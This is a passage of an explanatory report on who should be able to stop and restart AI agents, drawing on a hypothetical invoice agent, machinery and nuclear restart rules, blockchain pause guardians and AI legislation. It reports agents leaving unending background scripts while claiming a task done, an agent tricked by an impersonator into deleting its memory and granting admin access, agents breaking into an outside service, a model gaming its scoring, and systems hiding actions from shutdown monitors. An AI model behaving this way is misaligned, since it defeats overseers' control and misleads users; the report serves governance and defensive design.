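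Stopping an agent can also leave its work running. When Shapira and colleagues asked Ash to keep watch on a file, it launched two background scripts with no condition for ending them and reported that the setup was complete. Pausing the model would not end scripts like these, so the stop procedure also has to find and close them.

Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. The invoice agent needs both. It should lose access to the bank at once, but the program might keep running for a few seconds to finish recording a payment that the bank has already accepted, so that nobody pays it twice. Chemical plants build their shutdown sequence into an automatic system, and the wholesaler could similarly have a single button carry out both steps, so that a frightened clerk doesn't have to work out the order.

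### Needless and malicious stops

A stop that anyone can use also attracts pranks. The British rail operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes per use. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried about pranksters, and a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

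The wholesaler has less to fear from pranks, because it chooses its five operators and can record who pressed the button. Honest mistakes are more likely. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, two agents appeared to be stuck messaging each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. A pause would have given the owner time to find this out with little disruption.

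Railways use fines to deter misuse of alarms, but London's byelaws apply only to people who activate one "without reasonable cause". A company should likewise discipline people only for stopping the agent without reasonable cause. If it disciplines a clerk for a stop that was reasonable but turned out to be needless, the other operators will hesitate to stop the agent next time.

### What authentication a stop needs

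Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a stranger could give orders to the agent Ash by posing as its owner, Chris. A researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris". In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash detected that the user ID had not changed and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and hand over administrative access. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one found this route, so the case shows that the weakness exists but not how often such attempts succeed.

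Another agent can also send a false stop instruction. In the same study, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow a set of rules that the researcher could edit, then added a "holiday" on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash wrote to one of them to try to get it to shut down.

Both weaknesses arise when the agent judges who is giving the order. Perez argues that the check on a person's identity and authority should be as far out of the agent's control as the stop itself. Shapira and colleagues recommend cryptographic or multi-factor authentication, since a display name is easy to copy. The wholesaler could put the stop on a page outside the agent's reach, where each operator signs in with a password and a code from their phone.

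Every check can also block the right person. Suppose the sign-in fails for each operator 10% of the time, independently, because they have left their phone at home or forgotten a password. Each operator's chance of stopping a dangerous agent drops from 0.4 to 0.36, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds drops only from 0.92 to 0.89. If the sign-in system instead fails for everyone at once 10% of the time, the group's chance drops to 0.83. An agent could cause such a failure, much as OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal service in July 2026.

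The company therefore needs a second way to stop the agent that does not share the first one's weaknesses. An operator might phone the bank and give an agreed code word, and the bank would suspend the agent's credential. Where an agent controls a machine, anyone present can use a physical switch without signing in. Perez imagines a child alone with an overheating oven that an agent controls, who has no account but could press a button.

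People outside the group of five, such as a supplier who has not received a payment, may also be the first to spot trouble. They need a phone number that an operator will answer, but they don't need the power to stop the agent themselves. This is close to California's refinery rule, except that any of the five operators could then stop the agent.

The check should be stricter for commands that can do more harm. The impostor in *Agents of Chaos* did the lasting damage by deleting files and taking over administrative access, whereas a pause would have been easy to reverse. A company can accept a fairly light check for a pause if the right to pause carries no other power. A thief with a clerk's stop credentials could then hold up the wholesaler's invoices, at a cost of perhaps £500 each time, but could not erase the logs, change the agent's instructions or restart it.

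## Requiring several people to restart it

Once somebody has stopped the invoice agent, the wholesaler usually has time to investigate before restarting it. Three approvers who know nothing about the incident add little safety, so a restart rule has to specify what must be investigated before the vote as well as how many people must approve.

### The steps of a restart

Suppose the supplier never changed banks, and the false account number came from a fraudster's email. The wholesaler might then proceed as follows.

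| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Copy the logs, the agent's saved record and the email to storage that the agent cannot reach | Security engineer |
| Find the cause | Trace how the number got into the supplier database, and telephone the supplier | Security engineer traces; treasurer telephones |
| Fix | Restore the old number, and make every change of bank details wait for a person | Contractor who maintains the program |
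| Test | Send the same email, and variations on it, to a copy of the agent connected to a dummy bank | Security engineer |
| Approve | Read the evidence and vote separately | Treasurer, security engineer and finance director |
| Return in stages | Start with small invoices, and hold each payment until the evening | Treasurer sets the limits |
| Watch | Compare each payment with the supplier's earlier details for a week | Second clerk |

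One person can do more than one step, but people other than the contractor should test and approve the repair, because the contractor already believes that it works. EFCOG, an association of contractors at the US Energy Department's sites, applies the same principle to nuclear work. Whoever leads the review before a restart may not review work for which they are directly responsible. The security engineer investigates, tests and votes, so the quorum has one member who has read the logs, but a mistake in the investigation could affect the vote. The treasurer's phone call is a partial check on such a mistake.

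An AI model does not reply the same way every time, so passing one test is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the repaired agent would still accept one fraudulent email in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single test but about a 4% chance of passing thirty in a row. Running the test copy doesn't count as a restart as long as it can't make real payments.

Holding each payment until the evening gives the second clerk time to catch a mistake. Perez recommends such delays for irreversible actions, except where the delay would itself be dangerous. Most invoices allow weeks for payment, so waiting a few hours does the wholesaler almost no harm.

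Anthropic went through a similar sequence in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the model's public release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, citing a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. According to Perez, the company then trained a filter that blocked the method, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages until the worldwide relaunch on 1 July. The dispute was over who could use the model, and no agent was out of control, but the 19 days between the ban and the relaunch give some idea of how long a careful return can take even when everyone knows which fault to fix.

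Perez also recommends that an official order to stop an AI system should state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. A company can do something similar by having the clerk write down the reason when pressing the button, so that the approvers know which question they have to answer before the agent runs again.

### Resetting a machine and unlocking it

Factory machines have long had separate controls for releasing a stop and restarting. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. Somebody then has to start it deliberately. The stop control also takes priority over the start controls. On a machine with several control positions, using one position disables the others except for their stop controls. Anyone at a control position can therefore stop the machine, but only the person at the position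 in use can start it, and that person needs nobody else's consent.

Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that the international standard for emergency stops also requires a person to reset the stop at the device used to trigger it, so nobody can clear it from a control room. IDEC's *Intended resetting* adds that somebody must first check why the stop occurred and confirm that the machine is safe. Resetting on the spot probably helps with that check because it brings a person to where the danger was. Similarly, the wholesaler could require an approver to open the disputed invoice and the email before the approval button works.

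Machines must also not start unexpectedly when the power returns after a cut. Many hosting services, however, automatically relaunch a program that has stopped, as they would after a crash. The wholesaler should therefore record a stop outside the agent's program and have the launching software check that record before starting the agent. Otherwise the agent might restart without any approvals and be paying invoices again within a minute.

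Maintenance workers face a different danger, that somebody will start a machine while they are inside it. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, has each worker put a personal lock on the switch or valve that cuts off the machine's energy. Normally only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. A crew can hang its locks on a shared lockbox, and the machine then stays off until the last worker has finished.

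Lockout in effect requires unanimity. It works because each person only has to know whether they have finished and left the machine. Approvers who have to judge whether an agent is safe know much less, so requiring all of them to agree would block many sound restarts. The wholesaler could use locks for simple facts and a vote to judge whether the repair is adequate. The security engineer would release one lock after copying the logs, and the treasurer would release another after speaking to the supplier. The votes of any two of the three approvers might then be enough to accept the repair.

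Other parts of the rule suit software too. Workers must isolate a machine with something like a circuit breaker or a closed valve, and a push button doesn't count. Pausing the agent's program is like pressing a button, while revoking its bank credential is closer to opening the breaker. Sometimes workers can attach only a warning tag, which is like a message asking colleagues not to restart the agent. OSHA cautions that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

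To test a machine briefly, workers clear away people and tools, remove the locks, run it, then cut the power and put the locks back. A successful test of the invoice agent should also end with the test copy switched off and the real agent still waiting for approval.

### Restarting reactors and aircraft

On 22 February 1983, a safety system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey signalled a trip, or rapid shutdown, of a reactor. Two circuit breakers should have opened, but both stuck. An operator happened to trip the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff didn't notice the failure. Three days later, during another start-up, the breakers stuck again, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic signal.

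According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), staff discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when the commission's questions led them to recheck the computer printout from 22 February. The plant should not have been restarted between the two failures, and the evidence against doing so was already in its records. More signatures would have helped only if one of the signatories had read the printout closely.

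The plant's earlier repair is also a warning, because the breakers failed even though an expert had supervised the work and they had passed a test. After a breaker stuck on the neighbouring reactor in January, staff cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the trip devices on this one, supervised by a representative of the manufacturer. Their work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody had to review its quality. Both breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later. The NRC's initial investigation listed corrosion from improper lubrication in January among the possible causes. The agency's later *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

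Before the plant could run again, the NRC wanted new trip devices on the breakers and a measurement of the force needed to trip each one. The manufacturer expected no more than 31 ounces, but one of the six breakers investigators measured needed 38. The plant agreed to confirm that each breaker would trip at 31 ounces or less, which left approvers little to argue about. Other work, such as deciding how often to replace the devices, could wait until after the restart, with a six-month deadline. Dividing the work this way keeps approvers from holding up a restart over every possible improvement, but somebody has to enforce the later deadline.

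The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (July 1983) asked every American reactor operator to show how it ensured that staff fully understood the cause of an unplanned shutdown before restarting. Under the guidelines in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, staff should preserve the evidence, find the root cause, correct it and check that the safety systems responded properly. A manager who holds or has held a senior operator's licence and an engineer trained to analyse such events should then both agree to the restart. If either refuses, the reactor stays off until a review committee has examined the case. The committee also takes over if the staff cannot find the cause.

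The two reviewers have different training, so they should make fewer of the same errors. But the NRC did not insist on this arrangement at Salem itself. It accepted a procedure there in which a shift supervisor reports on the trip and the operations manager alone has final authority to approve the restart. A separate department also reviews every trip. So even in a nuclear plant, one person may make the decision using evidence from several people.

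Longer shutdowns get more oversight. The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* covers plants that stopped because of serious problems, and requires the agency to verify before restart that the repairs are sufficient. The 2023 version provides for an oversight panel and for activities that continue after the restart. A 2010 US Department of Energy order allows the department's nuclear facilities to restart only after readiness reviews and specified approvals.

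Aviation regulators attach conditions of this kind to a whole type of aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Each aircraft first needed new flight-control software, some rewiring and a test flight, and its pilots needed new training. European regulators decided separately and cleared it two months later.

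The Boeing 787, by contrast, returned to service before investigators had established why its batteries failed. Regulators grounded it in January 2013 after batteries overheated on two aircraft, and it was carrying passengers again within months. Boeing had added insulation between the battery cells and a steel box that vented smoke out of the aircraft, so that a battery fire would do little harm whatever started it.

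The wholesaler may face the same choice, because engineers often can't say why an AI model accepted one email and rejected another. If the agent can no longer change bank details without a person's confirmation, the approvers might reasonably restart it without a full explanation. Finding the cause is still better when possible, since a limit on bank details doesn't prevent other mistakes the same weakness might cause.

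### Pause guardians on blockchains

Some financial programs have separate stop and restart powers written into their code. These programs, called smart contracts, run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and may hold people's deposits and lend them out. No single company can stop them by turning off its computers, so their designers often give a guardian the power to pause them. The guardian is usually a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of keyholders sign.

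The lending service Compound introduced a strongly asymmetric version that several others have copied. According to the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet (2023), the guardian can halt new deposits, borrowing, transfers and the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, but only the service's normal process for approving changes can restart them. The guardian can't block withdrawals or loan repayments, so users can still leave during a pause. This limits the harm from a mistaken or malicious pause, which matters more when only a slow process can end it.

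Centrifuge's *Guardian*, the documentation of a service that runs across several blockchains, describes an instant emergency response and says that full resumption requires "multisig consensus". Outside signers from the security firm Cantina verify every guardian transaction. A pause stops messages between blockchains but not local deposits and withdrawals. The guardian can also block messages to a single blockchain. A separate group handles routine operations and cannot trigger a pause.

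In both designs the guardian is a multisig, so a stop may also need several signatures. The difference between stopping and restarting is partly in what each group may do. Neither document reports how long real pauses have lasted or what they cost, so both are better evidence of how designers prepare for emergencies than of how well those preparations work.

In *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion on the forum of the security company OpenZeppelin, developers disagreed about how many people should have to approve a pause. The first poster said a colleague favoured letting any one keyholder pause a contract, since a few seconds can decide how much an attacker steals. The poster preferred requiring two signatures, with two people always on call, because an attacker could time a pause to hurt a particular user. Another participant came to agree.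 A third participant proposed letting anyone on a list pause the contract but requiring two people on the list to resume it, so that colleagues could undo a pause by a rogue member.

That answer works only once, because the rogue member can pause the contract again as soon as the others resume it. The two who resume it also need a way to suspend that member's right to pause. But that power could also be used to stop an honest operator from pausing, so the wholesaler should require at least as many people for a suspension as for a restart.

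Letting one person order a stop is easier to justify for the wholesaler's agent than for these contracts. Pausing a contract on a blockchain can trap money that belongs to thousands of strangers, and attackers may be able to profit from the pause. A needless pause at the wholesaler costs a few hundred pounds and benefits almost nobody.

### Variants of the restart rule

Requiring a quorum is one of several ways to control a restart. Others include setting a time limit and specifying who may count towards the quorum. These methods differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

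| Rule | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A pause lapses unless someone extends it | The agent restarts | A danger can outlast the pause |
| Permission to run lapses unless someone renews it | The agent stops | Renewal can become a routine click |
| An approved restart takes effect after a fixed wait | The agent restarts at the end of the wait | Sound restarts wait too |
| Riskier restarts need more approvers | The agent stays stopped | Staff may describe a risky restart as a minor one |
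| The agent's owner cannot approve alone | The agent stays stopped | Small organisations run short of approvers |

Pauses that expire automatically protect people from an official who stops their business and then neglects the case. Perez cites America's Clean Air Act, which lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order by itself for up to sixty days when going to court is impracticable. He proposes that orders to stop AI systems also expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. This rule is riskier inside a company. If the wholesaler's pause expired after 24 hours, a stop on Friday evening would end on Saturday, probably before anyone had called the supplier. The wholesaler could instead hold a meeting at the deadline, or let the agent resume only harmless work such as reading and sorting invoices.

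Under renewable permission, an agent stops unless someone regularly authorises it to continue. The European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Perez describes proposals to build something similar into AI chips, which would keep working only while a manufacturer or regulator renewed their authorisation. This protects against an agent that blocks a stop command, because blocking the renewal also stops it. Automatic stopping is unsuitable where a sudden halt is dangerous, as it was for Baidu's taxis in Wuhan. The safeguard also depends on whoever renews the permission looking at the evidence each time. For the invoice agent, a bank credential that expires every evening would limit an undetected fault to a day, although the person renewing it each morning would soon do so out of habit.

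A fixed wait gives other people time to object. Centrifuge applies a 48-hour delay to changes in who controls its contracts, so that users can see them coming and react. A wait before a restart helps only if somebody outside the quorum is watching. At the wholesaler, the two clerks could get four hours' notice of an approved restart, and either could stop it again. But the wait delays every restart, including sound ones, and may delay urgent repairs too.

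Requiring more approvers for riskier restarts puts the effort where it is needed, but somebody has to classify the risk of each restart, and that should not be the person who wants the agent running again. The company can reduce disputes by basing the classification on facts such as payment limits, the accounts that the agent can reach, and whether anybody has found the cause of the stop.

The agent's owner is the manager whose work depends on it, so every delay affects them, but they may not bear the full loss from a mistaken restart. This is a reason to let the owner request a restart and supply evidence, but not approve it alone. The person who stopped the agent should not approve a restart alone either. They should tell the approvers what looked wrong, but they may be too quick to restart the agent if they are embarrassed by a false alarm. If these limits leave a small company with too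 few approvers, it could ask its outside accountant to serve as one, much as Centrifuge uses outside signers.

### Whether a hard restart discourages stopping

If restarting the agent takes three signatures and two days, a clerk who is only slightly suspicious, and who knows who will be annoyed by a false alarm, may let it run. This is the most serious objection to asymmetric authority, because it suggests that making the agent hard to restart discourages people from stopping it.

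The evidence for it is mostly indirect. Vermeer's point about the cost of shutdowns supports it, and the frequent interruptions of Claude Code, which its users can resume at once, may support it too. But people also hesitate for other reasons. Pilots who abandon a landing can try again within minutes without a committee's approval, and the riders at Davis station would have had no part in restarting the escalator. A lighter restart rule would therefore probably not solve the problem by itself.

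Even a moderate drop in operators' willingness to stop the agent could cancel the benefit of requiring another approver. With the earlier figures, if any two of three approvers can restart the agent, there is about a 17% chance that a danger either goes unnoticed or remains when the agent is wrongly restarted. Requiring all three approvers lowers this to about 8.5%. But if the stricter rule reduces each operator's chance of stopping a dangerous agent from 0.4 to 0.3, the figure returns to about 17%. The calculation assumes independent errors and a single restart request, but it suggests that a company that tightens its restart rule should then track how often people stop the agent.

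It is better to apply a lighter rule when the people involved have answered the question that caused the stop than to apply it to short pauses, as is usually proposed. OpenAI's halt in early July 2026 lasted only two days, and the restart was wrongful. The NRC's guidelines take a similar approach. Two people can approve a restart after a trip that they fully understand, and the committee examines the rest.

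At the wholesaler, the clerk and one approver could lift a pause together if the supplier has confirmed the new account over a trusted phone number and no payment has gone to the wrong account. Most of the roughly 12 needless stops a year might then end within an hour. Pauses that require a repair, or that nobody can explain, would go to the full quorum. Two people will occasionally lift a pause that three would have kept, especially if the fraudster also supplied the phone number, so the second clerk should later check the pauses lifted this way.

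The company can also give the work of restarting the agent to its owner instead of the person who stopped it. If the clerk only has to press the button and write one sentence, while the owner collects the evidence and convenes the approvers, even a long restart makes little work for the clerk. This doesn't weaken the quorum, so it is probably the first thing to try.

### Deadlock and absent approvers

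A quorum can fail because its members disagree or because they are away. Suppose each of the wholesaler's three approvers is available on a given day with probability 0.9, and approves a sound restart with probability 0.9 if available. The chance that all three approve it that day is about 53%. If any two are enough, the chance is about 91%. Giving each approver an equally reliable deputy raises the chance of unanimous approval to about 71%, provided that absences are independent, which they won't be during a public holiday.

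Deputies need the same access and training as the people they replace, and the company should name them before an incident. If the finance director picks a stand-in on the day, they may choose somebody who is sure to say yes. OSHA's rule for removing an absent worker's lock is a useful model. The employer must verify that the worker is not on the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal before they resume work. The employer must also establish the procedure in advance, and it must be as safe as having the worker remove the lock. For shift changes, the rule requires an orderly transfer of protection from one group of workers to the next. An approver going on holiday could likewise hand over an open case, along with the evidence and any unresolved doubts.

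Lost credentials can block a restart for longer than an absent person does. If a contract on a blockchain needs all of its keyholders to sign and one loses a key, the contract may stay paused permanently unless its code provides another way to restart it. Requiring only some of the keyholders to sign avoids this. A participant in the OpenZeppelin discussion cites the council of The Graph, a blockchain data service, whose members represent five groups. Six of ten signatures suffice, so four people can be missing without blocking a decision. The wholesaler can usually replace a lost password, but it should check that doing so doesn't depend on the agent or on the one person who is away.

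When the NRC's two reviewers disagree, the reactor stays off and the case goes to a committee with more expertise. The wholesaler could likewise keep the agent stopped while its outside accountant and a second security specialist consider a split vote. Repeated requests make a wrongful restart more likely, so a new vote should require new evidence, such as further tests or a smaller set of payments for the agent to handle.

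Keeping the agent off is a tolerable default only if essential work can continue without it. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops. For the wholesaler, that might mean two clerks who can still pay the twenty most urgent invoices a day by hand. They need to practise occasionally, because if they forget how, managers will press the approvers to sign off on a restart.

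## Who holds these powers under AI law and company rules

The wholesaler can choose its own stop and restart rules because few AI laws deal with stopping and hardly any with restarting. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may run again. Whoever runs the system therefore usually decides who may authorise a restart.

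Seven out of forty is less bad than it sounds, partly because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem and contain no stop requirement. If they counted as one, the figure would be seven out of 28. Several of the others are voluntary standards or company policies, which could hardly impose a legal duty. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for example, can suspend an unsafe driverless vehicle's authorisation under its transport code. Rules for returning to service are probably better developed in such laws, as they are for grounded aircraft.

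Only three of the seven instruments, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The measures in the other four apply to a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for every other customer.

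### The European Union's stop button

The EU AI Act requires a stop control only on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that pays suppliers probably doesn't qualify. If the wholesaler also buys a system that ranks job applicants, Article 14(4)(e) requires the company that supplies it to include a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The wholesaler assigns someone to oversee the system, and the Act doesn't require a second person's consent before the overseer presses the button, which comes close to letting one person stop the system alone. No public authority may use the button, and the Act does not define a safe state.

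Article 26(5) adds a duty for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the wholesaler has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the national authority. Perez objects that the supplier writes the instructions and the deployer gets no independent means of discovering such risks. The wholesaler's suspension also does not affect other customers. The Act specifies who must notify whom but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

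The duty to act can also pass to a company less able to carry it out. If the wholesaler put its own name on the recruitment system, it would normally become the legal provider, even if the original supplier still ran the model. The supplier would have to give the wholesaler reasonable technical access, but the Act requires that access for certifying the system, not for stopping it.

Public authorities can decide whether a system may stay on the market. A national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and the company must comply within at most fifteen working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers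 might keep a dangerous product off the market, but they are too slow to stop an agent from sending payments the same day.

The Act's closest equivalent to a restart quorum applies to biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with a name on a list. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt many of the most likely users. It applies to individual matches, not to restarting a stopped system, but it is a legal precedent for letting one person stop a process while requiring two to approve a step that could seriously harm someone.

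### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea lets many officials order a stop. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for making the request, and the request could go to the provider, a user or another agency. The wholesaler also lets any of several people order a stop, but its five operators know which control to use. A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

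Under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension, a recall or a reassessment. Perez considers this the most complete division of stop responsibilities in any national instrument he surveyed. A reassessment could serve as a check before a restart if the authorities made the restart depend on its result.

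Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a federal official stop a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, and it has not become law. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The wholesaler would be exempt, but the provider of its model might not be.

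These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, or another proportionate one, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither official would have to agree, so one person could order a stop, though the consultation would add some delay.

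The Secretary must first determine that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- The system, or someone else, sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
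- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of these need not involve any harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act early. But a credible warning that an incident is about to happen would not be enough. The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), is looser and describes a power over any AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm".

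The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have replied that the conditions were no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. The bill does not define "other structured testing", and the two sides might have had to settle whether the test qualified while the agents were still running.

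A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company can contest the order, but on a tight timetable.

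| Step | Deadline | What happens to the order meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | It stays in force |
| Secretary decides | Five days after the request | It stays in force, and silence counts as refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order | The bill does not suspend it |

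Because silence counts as refusal, a system stays off when the Secretary is too busy to respond, whether it is dangerous or safe, much as an absent approver holds up a restart at the wholesaler. Orders do not expire, and the bill has no procedure for lifting one after the company has fixed the problem. The request for reconsideration is a poor substitute, because 48 hours is rarely enough time to find a fault, repair it and test the repair. A company that finished on the tenth day would have to persuade the Secretary informally or ask a court to review an order that may have been justified when the Secretary issued it.

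Unlike a restart quorum, this obstacle does not require anyone to check whether the danger has passed. A short addition could fix that by stating what evidence the company must submit, who reviews it and how soon the reviewer must answer.

Under the bill, only the company that receives an order can ask the Secretary to reconsider it, so the wholesaler could not contest an order that stops its provider's model. Such an order would stop the wholesaler's agent along with those of thousands of other customers. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but paying invoices is very unlikely to count as that. The two clerks who can pay urgent invoices by hand would therefore be useful even if the wholesaler's own agent had done nothing wrong.

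### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to stop an AI system with the companies. A company knows its own system better than an official does, but it also loses revenue when it stops that system. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate in September, but Senator Rand Paul objected, as The Express Tribune (2026) reports in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His question about doctors mainly concerns which systems the law would cover, and H.R. 9917 addresses it by setting high cost and revenue thresholds.

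In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to halt a model, its training and every version of it under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown. Newsom revived parts of the bill in an executive order in September 2026, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutdown mechanism but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

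The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that companies develop independently verified shutdown plans and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's power would be a fallback if a company refused to contain its system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This lets the people who know the system act first, but the state would need a deadline for deciding that a company has refused. The recommendations would also cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

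Legislators still have to turn these recommendations into law, and Congress might override any laws they pass. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would override such laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models.

Another failed Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, did contain a restart rule. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so one person inside the company could have restarted it. That is reasonable for one conversation, where a delay might leave a distressed person without a reply, but it would be a weak safeguard for a system that serves millions.

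### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that the American government can already get an AI model stopped without a law written for that purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls. Its ban on foreign nationals included those who worked for Anthropic, and it also applied to a second model, Claude Mythos 5. Fable had filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

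The stop was much broader than the order, because Anthropic had no way to cut off foreign users alone. H.R. 9917 would require narrower controls, including the ability to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. But its emergency power might not have applied here, because the government's concern, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, does not clearly match any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

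The company disputed the government's reasons. It argued that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and open legal process. The directive was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not judge whether the stop was necessary.

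The staged return depended on both Anthropic, which built the new filter, and the government, which checked it. In effect, they formed a restart quorum of two. A shared error was less likely because their interests differed: Anthropic wanted to sell its models, while the government would have taken much of the blame for a harmful release. But they had no published standard for deciding when the filter was good enough, and a smaller company might have had less bargaining power.

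### Company safety frameworks and the Astra pause

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Most of these commitments apply before release. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's provides for halting further development at its highest risk level, called Critical, until adequate safeguards are specified. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios, which differ in what its competitors are doing. Perez found that none of the three frameworks covers stopping a model that is already running.

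Under Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, the people who oversee a system should understand when and how to interrupt it. Developers must also describe how to return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every place where the system runs. The wholesaler could ask its contractor for that last figure. But the standard doesn't require anyone to build the stop control.

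Companies sometimes do more than they commit to in their frameworks. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had undone part of a model's training in February after finding the model was gaming its scoring, and had frozen some training environments in April. It had announced neither step at the time. These voluntary stops are encouraging, but outsiders cannot check a restart if they don't know about the stop.

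OpenAI was more open about a pause that month. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks. It continued developing the model, but paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved Astra to isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools.

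This was a partial stop, applied only to activities that did not meet a standard. One advantage is that a team knows roughly what it must do to resume, but the team should not be the only judge of whether it has done so. OpenAI's promised rules on who may pause a run and approve its restoration would matter most for that decision.

### What the models and products do with a stop instruction

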